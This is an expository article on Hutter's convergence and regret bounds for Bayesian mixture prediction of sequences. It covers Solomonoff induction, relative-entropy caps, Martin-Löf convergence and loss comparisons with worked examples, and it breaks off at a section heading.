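# Hutter's convergence and loss bounds for Bayesian sequence prediction

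## Predicting a sequence whose source is unknown

Bayesian sequence prediction forecasts the next symbol of a sequence when the process that produces the symbols is unknown. The forecaster lists candidate processes, gives each a weight, predicts with their weighted average, and updates the weights as symbols come in. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2003) compared this forecaster with one that knows the true process. He proved that the averaged predictions approach the true probabilities, and that someone who acts on them loses only slightly more in total than someone who acts on the true probabilities.

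The setting is simple to state. Symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, … arrive one at a time from a finite alphabet, such as {sunny, rainy}. A probability distribution μ, the true distribution, generates them. Write μ(x₁…xₙ) for the probability that the sequence begins with the string x₁…xₙ. The probability of the next symbol given everything so far is then a ratio:

μ(x_t | past) = μ(x₁…x_t) / μ(x₁…x_{t−1})

Successive symbols need not be independent. Tomorrow's weather, for example, may depend on the whole weather record. The true distribution may even be deterministic, assigning probability one to a single infinite sequence, so the setting covers the digits of π as well as coin tosses.

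The distribution μ is unknown, but it belongs to a known hypothesis class M, which is a finite or countably infinite set of distributions.

### The mixture and its weights

Before any data arrive, every hypothesis ν in M has a prior weight w_ν greater than zero, and the weights sum to one. The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted average:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w_ν · ν(x₁…xₙ), summed over all ν in M

Hutter reads the weights as prior degrees of belief. For a finite class, equal weights are one possible choice.

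The formula has no explicit learning in it, but learning appears as soon as one divides to get the probability of the next symbol. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, a companion paper, rewrites the prediction as an average with moving weights:

ξ(x_t | past) = Σ w_ν(past) · ν(x_t | past)

After x_t arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis ν by ν(x_t | past) / ξ(x_t | past). A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it gave x_t a higher probability than the average ξ did, and loses weight if it gave x_t a lower one.

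Suppose the class contains two hypotheses about the weather. The probability of rain each day is 0.1 under the dry hypothesis and 0.5 under the wet one. Each starts with weight 0.5, so the mixture's first forecast is a 0.3 chance of rain. If the first day is sunny, an outcome with probability 0.9 under the dry hypothesis and 0.7 under the mixture, the dry hypothesis's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.7, or about 0.64, and the next day's chance of rain falls to about 0.24. If the first day is rainy, the dry hypothesis's weight falls to one sixth and the chance of rain rises to about 0.43. After five sunny days and no rain, the dry hypothesis has about 95 percent of the weight and the forecast chance of rain is about 0.12, close to the 0.1 that would be correct if the dry hypothesis were true.

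Instead of averaging over hypotheses, a predictor could pick the one that best fits the data so far and use it as if it were true. Merhav and Feder (1998), in their survey *Universal Prediction*, call this the plug-in approach and regard it as a heuristic without a deep justification in general. Their example is a coin of unknown bias. If the first ten tosses are all zeros, the best-fitting bias assigns probability 0 to a one, so the first one to appear refutes the forecast. A uniform average over all possible biases gives Laplace's rule, which still assigns probability 1/12 to a one after ten zeros.

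The mixture has one property on which nearly everything later depends. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so deleting terms can only make the sum smaller. Delete all of them but one, and what remains is

ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w_ν · ν(x₁…xₙ), for every ν in M and every string

This property is called dominance. For the five sunny days above, the dry hypothesis gives probability 0.590 and the mixture 0.311, just above the minimum of 0.295 that dominance guarantees. The factor w_ν does not depend on the length of the string, so with two equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture always gives a string at least half the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, whether the string covers five days or five thousand. The changing weights make it easier to see why the mixture learns, but Hutter remarks that, with one exception, the proofs in the companion paper require only dominance.

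### Four ways to measure how far off a forecast is

Hutter measures how closely ξ approaches μ using several distances between probability distributions over the next symbol. In the table, p is a symbol's true probability, q is the probability the mixture assigns to it, and each sum runs over the alphabet. The numbers come from the weather example with the dry hypothesis true, so p is 0.9 for sun and 0.1 for rain.

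| Distance | Formula | Before any data (q = 0.7, 0.3) | After five sunny days (q ≈ 0.88, 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | Σ p ln(p/q) | 0.116 | 0.0020 |
| Squared distance | Σ (p − q)² | 0.080 | 0.0008 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.066 | 0.0010 |
| Absolute distance | Σ ∣p − q∣ | 0.400 | 0.040 |

Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true and the predicted probability. It is the least intuitive of the four. It is not symmetric in p and q, and it becomes infinite if the forecast rules out something that can happen (dominance prevents this for ξ). Its advantage is that the logarithm turns the probability of a string, which is a product of one-step probabilities, into a sum. The relative entropies of the steps therefore add up to a quantity about the whole string, to which dominance applies directly.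 If d_t is the relative entropy at step t, and D_n is its expected total under μ over the first n steps, then D_n stays below a constant that depends only on the true distribution's prior weight, however large n becomes.

The other distances are easier to interpret. Squared distance is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities. Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, which makes it more sensitive to errors about rare symbols. Absolute distance is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Squared distance and squared Hellinger distance never exceed relative entropy, as both columns of the table illustrate, so any upper bound on relative entropy also applies to them. Absolute distance can be larger than relative entropy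 d, but never larger than √(2d).

### From forecasts to losses

People seldom want a probability for its own sake. They want to decide something. So at each step the predictor takes an action before it sees the next symbol, and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the symbol. Hutter illustrates this with a walker who must choose between an umbrella and sunglasses:

| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
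|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Taking the umbrella on a rainy day is the right decision but still brings a loss of 0.3, because the walker would have preferred sun. If rain has probability r, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2r with the umbrella and r with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when r exceeds 1/8.

The mixture predictor is compared with an informed predictor, which is given μ and at every step takes the action with the least expected loss under μ. The mixture predictor follows the same rule with ξ in place of μ. Both predict the same sequence. Over n steps, the informed predictor has expected total loss L_μ and the mixture predictor has L_ξ, with both expectations taken under μ. The difference L_ξ − L_μ is the regret. It is never negative, because no predictor that relies only on the past can have a lower expected loss than the informed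 one.

If the dry hypothesis is true, even the informed predictor, which chooses sunglasses every day, gets soaked on one day in ten, so its expected loss stays at 0.1 a day. The mixture predictor starts with a forecast of 0.3 and takes the umbrella, at an expected loss of 0.12. If the weather stays sunny, its forecast is still 0.135 after four days, so it takes the umbrella on the fifth day and changes to sunglasses on the sixth. By then, not knowing the source has added 0.02 to its expected loss on each of five days, or 0.1 in total. Rain on the sixth day would make it return to the umbrella for a while.

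The actions need not correspond to the symbols, and there may be more or fewer actions than symbols. When an action is a guess at the next symbol, with loss 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the total loss is the number of errors. Much of the earlier work deals with this special case.

### Solomonoff induction

So far M could be any countable class. The most ambitious choice goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to predict with a weighted average over all computer programs, giving longer programs less weight. Leonid Levin later reformulated the idea as a mixture over probability distributions. In that form, Solomonoff induction is the Bayes mixture in which M contains every semicomputable hypothesis and each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal machine.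 A hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. The weights may sum to less than one, but the argument for dominance still holds.

A hypothesis is semicomputable if some program can produce rising approximations that converge to its probabilities. The program need not show how close the current approximation is. The class also includes semimeasures, in which the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The missing probability corresponds to programs that print the string and then run forever without printing more. An equivalent definition uses the probability that a universal machine's output begins with a given string when its input bits come from fair coin flips. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) states that the two definitions are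 equal up to a constant factor.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the use of semicomputable semimeasures, a wider class than the computable distributions, as an attempt to get round an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. A mixture over all computable distributions does learn every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable and falls outside the class it averages over. The class of semicomputable semimeasures does contain its own mixture. This only partly avoids Putnam's argument, because prediction requires dividing one approximated quantity by another, and the quotient is not semicomputable, so no program can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

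### How the 2003 results came about

Solomonoff proved the first convergence theorem in 1978, for binary sequences. He showed that if the true distribution is computable, the expected squared differences between his predictions and the true probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite sequence. This establishes convergence, but Hutter pointed out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that it leaves open how many more errors Solomonoff's predictor might make than the informed one. For example, the informed predictor might err at step n with probability about 1/n², and Solomonoff's with probability about 1/n. The expected number of errors would then be finite for the informed predictor and infinite for Solomonoff's. The 1978 theorem does not exclude this, but Hutter proved that it cannot happen.

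Merhav and Feder had meanwhile given a bound for any bounded loss function and any class of sources, but it keeps growing with the number of predictions even where the informed predictor loses almost nothing. Two conference papers by Hutter in 2001 then extended his error bounds in different directions. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* allowed general losses but kept to binary sequences. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* counted only errors but allowed any finite alphabet. The binary theorems do not simply carry over to larger alphabets, even though letters can be encoded as bits, because a predictor of letters must predict a whole block of bits at once, while a predictor of bits gets feedback after each one.

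The 2003 paper covers general losses and general finite alphabets together. It began as a 2001 technical report from IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, and later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*.

### What the results assume

Hutter assumes that μ belongs to M, that the loss is bounded, and that the predictor's decisions do not influence the sequence. He assumes nothing else about the structure of M or the loss function.

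The strength of the assumption that μ belongs to M depends on the class. It is a strong assumption if M contains only two weather hypotheses. For the semicomputable class, Hutter considers it very weak because, he argues, all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Sterkenburg objects that it is still a substantive assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. The restriction on losses is milder, since any bounded range can be rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1. Hutter notes that the loss table may even change from step to step or depend on the history.

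The assumption about decisions holds for the walker, whose umbrella has no effect on the weather, but fails for an agent such as AIXI, whose actions change what it will observe next. Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical model of general intelligence that extends Solomonoff induction from sequences to environments that respond to actions. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon. The expectation is an average over all computable environments consistent with its history, with more weight on those that have shorter programs.

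## How fast the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities

The expected total relative entropy between the true distribution and the mixture never exceeds ln(1/w_μ), where w_μ is the true distribution's prior weight. The proof is short. Along any string, the one-step log ratios add up to a single log ratio:

ln [μ(x₁)/ξ(x₁)] + … + ln [μ(xₙ | past)/ξ(xₙ | past)] = ln [μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)]

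Averaged over strings drawn from μ, the left side becomes D_n. On the right side, dominance keeps μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ) at or below 1/w_μ for every string, so the average of its logarithm is at most ln(1/w_μ). Therefore

D_n ≤ ln(1/w_μ), for every n

With N equally weighted hypotheses this cap equals ln N, and doubling the size of the class adds only 0.69.

Suppose the class contains a fair coin and a source that produces only ones, each with weight 1/2, and the second source is the true one. The relative entropy at each step then equals the mixture's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurred.

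| Step | Mixture's probability of a one | Log loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.182 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.944 | 0.057 | 0.633 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.030 | 0.662 |

The running total approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the cap. If the coin is the true source instead, the expected total also approaches ln 2. In that case, the first zero rules out the source of ones, and the mixture's predictions are exactly right from then on.

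The cap does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose the coin is replaced with a source that produces a million ones and then only zeros, and the true source produces only ones. The two hypotheses agree for the first million steps, so the mixture predicts perfectly. At the next step it assigns probability 1/2 to a one and incurs the whole ln 2 at once.

### From the total to single predictions

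Squared distance and squared Hellinger distance never exceed relative entropy, so the bound on total expected relative entropy also applies to their expected totals. This is the core of Theorem 1 in Hutter's 2003 paper. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, and its terms then tend to zero. The difference between the mixture's probability and the true one therefore tends to zero with probability one for every symbol, whether or not that symbol occurs.

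The cap also limits how often the mixture can be badly wrong. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the cap ln(1/w_μ) is 6.93. Each step at which some symbol's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared distance, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693. A refinement in Hutter's companion paper halves this bound by applying the same cap to the sum of half the squared absolute distance. If one symbol's probability is 0.1 too high, the others must be 0.1 too low in total, so the absolute distance is at least 0.2. Each such step then adds at least 0.02 to the sum, and the expected number is at most 347.

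Convergence of the difference is a weak guarantee for rare symbols. If a symbol's true probability tends to zero, a forecast ten times too high also converges in this sense. Theorem 1 therefore includes a result about the ratio ξ_t/μ_t, where ξ_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the mixture and the true distribution gave to the symbol that actually came at step t. The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance h_t. Given the past, the expected value of (√(ξ_t/μ_t) − 1)² under μ is

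Σ μ_t (√(ξ_t/μ_t) − 1)² = Σ (√ξ_t − √μ_t)² ≤ h_t ≤ d_t

where the sums run over the symbols that μ considers possible. Adding up over all steps gives at most ln(1/w_μ) once more, so √(ξ_t/μ_t), and with it the ratio itself, tends to 1 with probability one.

Peter Gács had already used martingale theory to prove that the ratio ξ_t/μ_t tends to 1. Under μ, the expected next value of ξ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) is never above its current value, and a theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that such a non-negative quantity converges to a finite limit with probability one. Dominance keeps the limit above zero, so the factor by which the quantity changes at each step, ξ_t/μ_t, must tend to 1. Hutter's proof needs only elementary inequalities and, unlike the martingale argument, gives a rate. With 1,024 hypotheses, the expected number of steps at which ξ_t/μ_t lies outside the range from 0.81 to 1.21 is at most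 693.

The restriction to symbols that occur is necessary, as Hutter shows with an example of two hypotheses. At step t, the true distribution μ gives a 1 probability 1/(2t³), and the alternative ν gives it 1/(2t²). An endless run of zeros has probability 0.45 under μ and 0.36 under ν, so even such a run would not eliminate ν, which would keep about 44 percent of the weight if the two started equal. After only zeros, the mixture at step 100 then gives a 1 about 45 times its true probability, and this factor grows in proportion to t. The absolute difference is still negligible, since the mixture's probability is 0.000022 and the true one is 0.0000005.

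### Small errors and the distant future

Absolute distance, and with it total variation, behaves less well when summed. Since a_t ≤ √(2d_t), where a_t is the absolute distance at step t, Hutter obtains only

expected total absolute distance over n steps ≤ √(2n·D_n)

For the 1,024 hypotheses, this bound allows a total error of 372 over ten thousand steps and 3,723 over a million. The bound on the average error per step falls from 0.037 to 0.0037, but the bound on the total grows without limit. The total error can be infinite even when the sum of squared errors is finite. For example, errors of size 1/t sum to infinity, but their squares sum to about 1.64.

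Small errors matter when the forecast covers more than the next symbol. Suppose the true source produces only 0s, and a forecaster that is not a mixture assigns probability 1/(t+1) to a 1 at step t, independently of the past. Its next-symbol forecasts converge to the truth. But at every step it assigns probability zero to an endless run of 0s, so it still predicts with certainty that a 1 will eventually appear.

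A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 rules this out for the Bayes mixture. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, contrasts their infinite-horizon forecasting with the one-step-ahead kind. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the theorem requires the forecaster to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, a condition called absolute continuity. The two conditional distributions over the entire future then merge in total variation with probability one, which means that the largest disagreement about any future event, such as whether a one will ever appear, tends to zero. The mixture meets the condition because dominance holds for all events, not only for finite strings. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary.

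The 1962 theorem is stronger in that it covers merging over the whole future, which implies convergence for the next symbol. However, it gives no rate. Hutter's bound gives one, but only for predictions one step ahead.

### How reliable the rate is

An expected total of 6.93 is compatible with a small chance of a very large total. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its expectation with probability at most 1/k, gives only 693 as a limit that holds with probability 99 percent. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, improved greatly on this for the squared Hellinger distance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

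total squared Hellinger distance ≤ ln(1/w_μ) + 2 ln(1/δ)

The proof uses a technique from a 1987 paper by Vladimir Vovk. At each step, it defines a third distribution with probabilities proportional to √(μ_t·ξ_t). The normalizing sum of these square roots is at most exp(−h_t/2). Multiplying along a string and applying dominance shows that the third distribution gives the string probability at least √w_μ · μ(x₁…xₙ) · exp(½Σh_t). Since the probabilities of all strings of length n sum to one, the expected value of exp(½Σh_t) under μ is at most 1/√w_μ. Applying Markov's inequality to this exponential, instead of to the total Σh_t itself, gives the result.

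Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, found the counterpart for relative entropy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

total relative entropy ≤ e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ))

The proof divides the sequence into blocks, ending a block when its relative entropy exceeds e times the cap set at its start. By Markov's inequality, each block ends with probability at most 1/e, so the probability of reaching n blocks falls exponentially with n. The cap depends on the weight of μ when the block starts, which may be below its prior weight but is unlikely to be far below. The two logarithms in the bound come from the number of blocks and the cap.

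For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the limits are as follows.

| Chance of exceeding the limit | Squared Hellinger distance | Relative entropy | Relative entropy, by Markov's inequality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 110 | 69 |
| 1% | 16.1 | 213 | 693 |
| 0.1% | 20.7 | 344 | 6,931 |

The total relative entropy can grow much faster than the total squared Hellinger distance, as the example of the coin and the source of ones shows. Suppose the coin is the true source and happens to produce a long run of ones. With each further one, the mixture puts more weight on the wrong hypothesis, and the probability it gives to a zero roughly halves. The one-step relative entropy therefore grows by about 0.35 per step, and the total grows with the square of the run's length. The squared Hellinger distance levels off near 0.59 per step, so its total grows only in proportion to the length. Lattimore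 and colleagues use this pair of sources to prove that their bound is close to the best possible. If the coin's prior weight is 1/1,024, the total relative entropy exceeds 27 with probability at least 1 percent. This lower bound is an eighth of the upper bound, but both depend on δ and w_μ in nearly the same way.

### What the forecaster can know about its own error

All these bounds concern the distance between ξ and μ, which a forecaster who does not know μ cannot observe. Lattimore and colleagues therefore looked for an upper bound on the current error that the forecaster can compute from the data. When all hypotheses have equal weight, the forecaster discards any hypothesis once the probability it assigns to the data falls below δ times the mixture's. The bound is the largest squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's next prediction and that of any remaining hypothesis. With probability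 at least 1 − δ, the true distribution is never discarded, so the bound holds at every step.

The computed figures also have a finite total, but it is much larger because it scales with 1/w_μ, up to logarithmic factors, instead of with ln(1/w_μ). For 1,024 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the formula allows a total of about 118,000, against 16.1 for the actual error. The worst case arises when only one hypothesis at a time disagrees with the mixture. If that hypothesis has little weight, it hardly changes the prediction, so the mixture is probably close to the truth, but the forecaster cannot rule out that the hypothesis is right. The method does better in easier cases. For classes of biased coins, it performed about as well as Hoeffding's bound, the standard confidence bound for independent trials.

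A learner can use such a figure to decide when to abstain. In the "Knows What It Knows" framework, a learner must either predict accurately or abstain. Lattimore and colleagues' learner abstains whenever its computed bound exceeds a tolerance ε. With K equally weighted hypotheses, it abstains at most on the order of (K/ε)·ln(K/δ) times, with high probability.

### Convergence on individual random sequences

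Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. Under a fair coin, every individual infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular one. The Martin-Löf random sequences are the natural candidates for a specific set of sequences on which the predictions converge.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) gives the usual definition of Martin-Löf randomness, which is based on tests. A test is a program that lists, for each level n = 1, 2, 3, …, a collection of strings such that a sequence drawn from μ begins with one of them with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, it begins with one of the listed strings. A sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ if it fails no test, which implies, for example, that it obeys the law of large numbers. The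 set of these random sequences has probability one under μ.

Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition of randomness that uses Solomonoff's universal mixture ξ. Under this definition, a sequence is random with respect to a computable μ if ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c·μ(x₁…xₙ) for some constant c and all n. Dominance gives the opposite inequality, so the ratio ξ/μ stays between two positive constants on a random sequence, but these bounds don't imply that the ratio converges. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated in a textbook that the predictions converge on all random sequences, but the proof had a gap. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) asked whether the result was true.

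The mixture ξ's predictions can fail to converge to the true probabilities on some random sequences, because the ratio between the probability ξ gives the sequence so far and its true probability can oscillate between its bounds forever. Hutter and Muchnik construct an example by defining a binary sequence α digit by digit. The nth digit is 0 if ξ gives the first n − 1 digits followed by 0 a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. By induction, ξ never gives a beginning of α more probability than a fair coin does, so α is random with respect to the coin. They then define ν as the uniform distribution restricted to sequences that come before α in dictionary order. No program computes α, but a program can approach it from below in this order, which makes ν semicomputable. Wherever the next digit of α is 0, any sequence that has matched α so far and comes before it must also continue with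 0, so ν predicts 0 with certainty. A new mixture that gives ν weight 8/9 and the old ξ weight 1/9 still dominates every semicomputable hypothesis, but at a fixed share of steps it gives the next digit of α a probability of at least 2/3, where the true probability is 1/2.

This left open whether a better choice of weights would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that none does, because every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random with respect to the fair coin. Saarinen extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable distribution whose one-step probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

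The failures have total probability zero, so the bounds above still hold. They also do not occur under a stricter notion of randomness. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal mixture converges on the 2-random sequences, which pass even tests that can use a solution to the halting problem. It is still open whether some universal predictor that is not a mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

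Hutter and Muchnik constructed a semicomputable predictor that, for every computable μ, converges on all sequences that are Martin-Löf random with respect to μ. It averages over a narrower class that excludes most semimeasures, so it does not dominate every semicomputable hypothesis. They could not establish how fast it converges on an individual sequence, and Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists that rate as the major remaining question.

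The difficulty comes from the universal mixture's incomputability. Hutter and Muchnik show that if ξ and μ are both computable and ξ dominates μ, the total squared Hellinger distance between their predictions is finite on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ. A mixture of 1,024 computable distributions therefore converges on every such sequence. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) characterises Martin-Löf randomness itself by a weak form of merging between computable distributions, with relative entropy as the distance.

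## How much extra loss the mixture predictor can suffer

The cap on relative entropy also limits what it costs not to know the source. Let L be the informed predictor's expected total loss over n steps, and D the expected total relative entropy, which is at most ln(1/w_μ). For losses between 0 and 1, Theorem 2 of Hutter's 2003 paper bounds the regret, the mixture predictor's extra expected loss:

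regret ≤ D + √(4LD + D²) ≤ 2D + 2√(LD)

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, D is at most 6.93. If the informed predictor loses 100 over 1,000 steps, the mixture predictor loses at most 60.0 more by the tighter formula and 66.5 more by the looser one. Neither formula contains the number of steps, the size of the alphabet or the number of actions. For a given D, only L matters:

| Informed predictor's loss L | Largest possible regret | Regret as a share of L |
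|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | – |
| 100 | 60.0 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 533.5 | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,272 | 0.5% |

If L stays finite over an infinite sequence, so does the mixture predictor's loss. If L grows without limit, the regret may grow too, but no faster than √L, so the ratio of the two losses tends to 1. No predictor that relies only on the past has a lower expected loss than the informed one, so none can do much better than the mixture predictor. If the mixture predictor's expected loss is 160, for example, no such predictor can have an expected loss below 93 on the same source.

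All these figures are expectations. Hutter suggested future work on a bound showing that the ratio of the actual losses is close to 1 with high probability.

### From one step to the total

The mixture predictor takes a worse action than the informed one only when ξ ranks that action at least as high. In that case ξ and μ must differ, and the difference uses up some of the limited relative entropy. Hutter turns this into an inequality for a single step. Let l_μ and l_ξ be the two predictors' expected losses at that step and d the relative entropy. Then for every A > 0,

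l_ξ ≤ (1 + A)·l_μ + (2 + 1/A)·d

The hard part is proving this for any number of symbols. Hutter fixes the true probabilities and looks for the mixture probabilities that come closest to violating the inequality. The only candidates are ξ = μ, where the inequality clearly holds, and points where the two actions have equal expected loss under ξ. At those points, the gap between the two sides can be written as a linear function of ξ's probabilities. These probabilities must satisfy two linear constraints, since they sum to one and give the two actions equal expected loss. A linear function under two such constraints takes its minimum where at most two probabilities are positive, so it is enough to check alphabets of two symbols. For two symbols, Hutter replaces the relative entropy with the smaller squared distance and checks the boundaries and turning points by algebra.

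The one-step inequality holds after every history, so one can add it up over the steps and take expectations:

regret ≤ 2D + A·L + D/A

Decreasing A shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last. The best choice is A = √(D/L), which makes both terms equal to √(LD) and gives the looser form of the theorem. In the example with L = 100, A is 0.26 and both terms are 26.3.

The tighter form follows in the same way if 1 + A/4 + 1/A can replace 2 + 1/A in the one-step inequality. Hutter says it can, but postpones the proof, which he describes as very long and involving some numerical or graphical analysis. His 2001 conference paper on general losses cites technical report IDSIA-09-01 for this proof, and his website gives the same report number for the 2003 paper. The 2003 paper therefore fully proves the example's bound of 66.5, but not the bound of 60.0.

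For prediction errors, the companion paper does contain a complete proof of the tighter form, and it is short. Suppose the two predictors guess different symbols, and μ gives the informed predictor's guess x more probability than the mixture predictor's. Since ξ ranks the two symbols the other way round, or equally, the squared distance s between ξ and μ is at least x²/2. The one-step regret x is therefore at most √(2s). Summing over steps gives

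regret ≤ √(2QS)

where Q is the expected number of steps with different guesses and S is the expected total squared distance. When the guesses differ, at least one is wrong, so Q is at most the two predictors' errors combined, or 2L plus the regret. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives regret ≤ S + √(4LS + S²), and S never exceeds D.

Hutter also shows that S cannot replace D in the bound for losses in general. Suppose a false alarm has loss 0.1 and a missed event has loss 1. The event never happens, but ξ gives it probability 0.1. The mixture predictor raises the alarm because its expected loss under ξ is 0.09 with the alarm and 0.1 without it. Its regret is 0.1, but with S = 0.02 in place of D and L = 0, the bound would be only 0.04.

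The proofs depend on the hypothesis class only through D, so they also cover continuous classes if D can be bounded there. In that case, D grows slowly with n instead of staying below a constant. For a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior, if the true probability of heads is 0.1, Hutter's formula bounds D by about 3.7 after 1,000 tosses and about 7.2 after a million. In the first 1,000 tosses, the informed predictor is expected to make 100 errors, and the regret is at most about 43.

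### Comparison with the earlier bound

Merhav and Feder's bound for general losses is √(2nD). It comes from a simpler one-step inequality, in which the regret is at most the absolute distance between ξ and μ, which is at most √(2d). They noted that their bound might not be tight.

| Steps n | Informed loss L | Hutter, tighter form | Hutter, looser form | Merhav and Feder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 117.7 |
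| 1,000 | 500 | 124.9 | 131.6 | 117.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 3,723 |

At 1,000 steps, the tighter form of Hutter's bound is smaller than Merhav and Feder's when L is below about 441. For long sequences, this threshold approaches an average loss of one half per step. Hutter's bound is at most √2 times Merhav and Feder's, plus a constant, but Merhav and Feder's can exceed Hutter's by any factor, because √(2nD) grows with n however small L is.

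The simpler inequality shows that the one-step regret tends to zero with probability one, because the absolute distance does. Theorem 2 does not show this, because the total regret may be infinite. The expected sum of the squared one-step regrets is at most 2D, so with 1,024 hypotheses the expected number of steps with a regret above 0.1 is at most 1,386.

The actions need not converge, but near the threshold where the best action changes, the wrong action is almost as good as the right one. The walker takes the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 1/8. If the true chance is 0.12 and the forecast is 0.13, the walker wrongly takes the umbrella, which raises the expected loss only from 0.120 to 0.124.

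### When the regret reaches the bound

Hutter's companion paper gives a class of sources for which the tighter bound holds with equality. Each source has its own list of n target bits. At step t, it produces the t-th target bit with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the other bit with probability (1 − ε)/2, independently of the past. The class contains one source for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists, all with equal weight. Earlier bits therefore carry no information about later ones, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each bit value at every step.

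With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the informed predictor guesses the target bits and makes 450 errors on average. The mixture predictor faces a tie at every step. If it always guesses 0 and the target bits are all 1, it makes 550 errors on average, a regret of 100. The total squared distance S is 5, so the bound for prediction errors is 5 + √(4·450·5 + 25) = 100, which exactly matches the regret. With D in place of S, the bound is 100.1, so the general loss bound can't be improved much either without restricting the losses or the class.

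The example shows that the bound is tight in terms of D, but not that it is tight in terms of the prior weight, because ln(1/w_μ) is 693 here, more than a hundred times D. Hutter gives a weaker example for the prior weight. It uses only two hypotheses, whose probabilities of a 1 lie on either side of one half and slowly approach it. If the true hypothesis starts with very little weight, the regret grows like √(L·ln(1/w_μ)) divided by ln n.

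Averaged over all 2ⁿ sources, every predictor makes n/2 errors, even one that uses the past more cleverly than always guessing 0. So every predictor makes at least 500 errors on at least one source, which is a regret of at least 50. Hutter therefore proved that no predictor can have a bound less than half as large, and left open whether the remaining factor-of-two gap can be closed.

In several common cases, the regret stays finite however much the informed predictor loses:

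- If the predictor announces a probability and suffers the log loss, the regret is exactly D. Log loss is unbounded, so Theorem 2 does not apply, but it is not needed.
- Under quadratic loss for binary sequences, the one-step regret is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The total is again at most ln(1/w_μ).
- If the loss counts errors on a binary sequence and the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by more than ε, the regret is at most ln(1/w_μ)/ε². A wrong choice of symbol then requires a forecast that is off by more than ε, which can't happen often.

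For 1,024 hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the last of these limits is 693. If the informed predictor errs on 40 percent of steps, this limit becomes smaller than the general bound after about 42,000 steps.

Deterministic sources allow a simpler argument. If the mixture predictor guesses the wrong symbol, ξ gave the actual one a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss at that step is at least ln 2. The total log loss is at most ln(1/w_μ), so the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w_μ) errors. For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, that is ten errors, where Theorem 2 allows 13.9. No deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than ten if the class contains one sequence for each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, because one of those sequences makes all of its first ten guesses wrong.

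### Whether another predictor could be better

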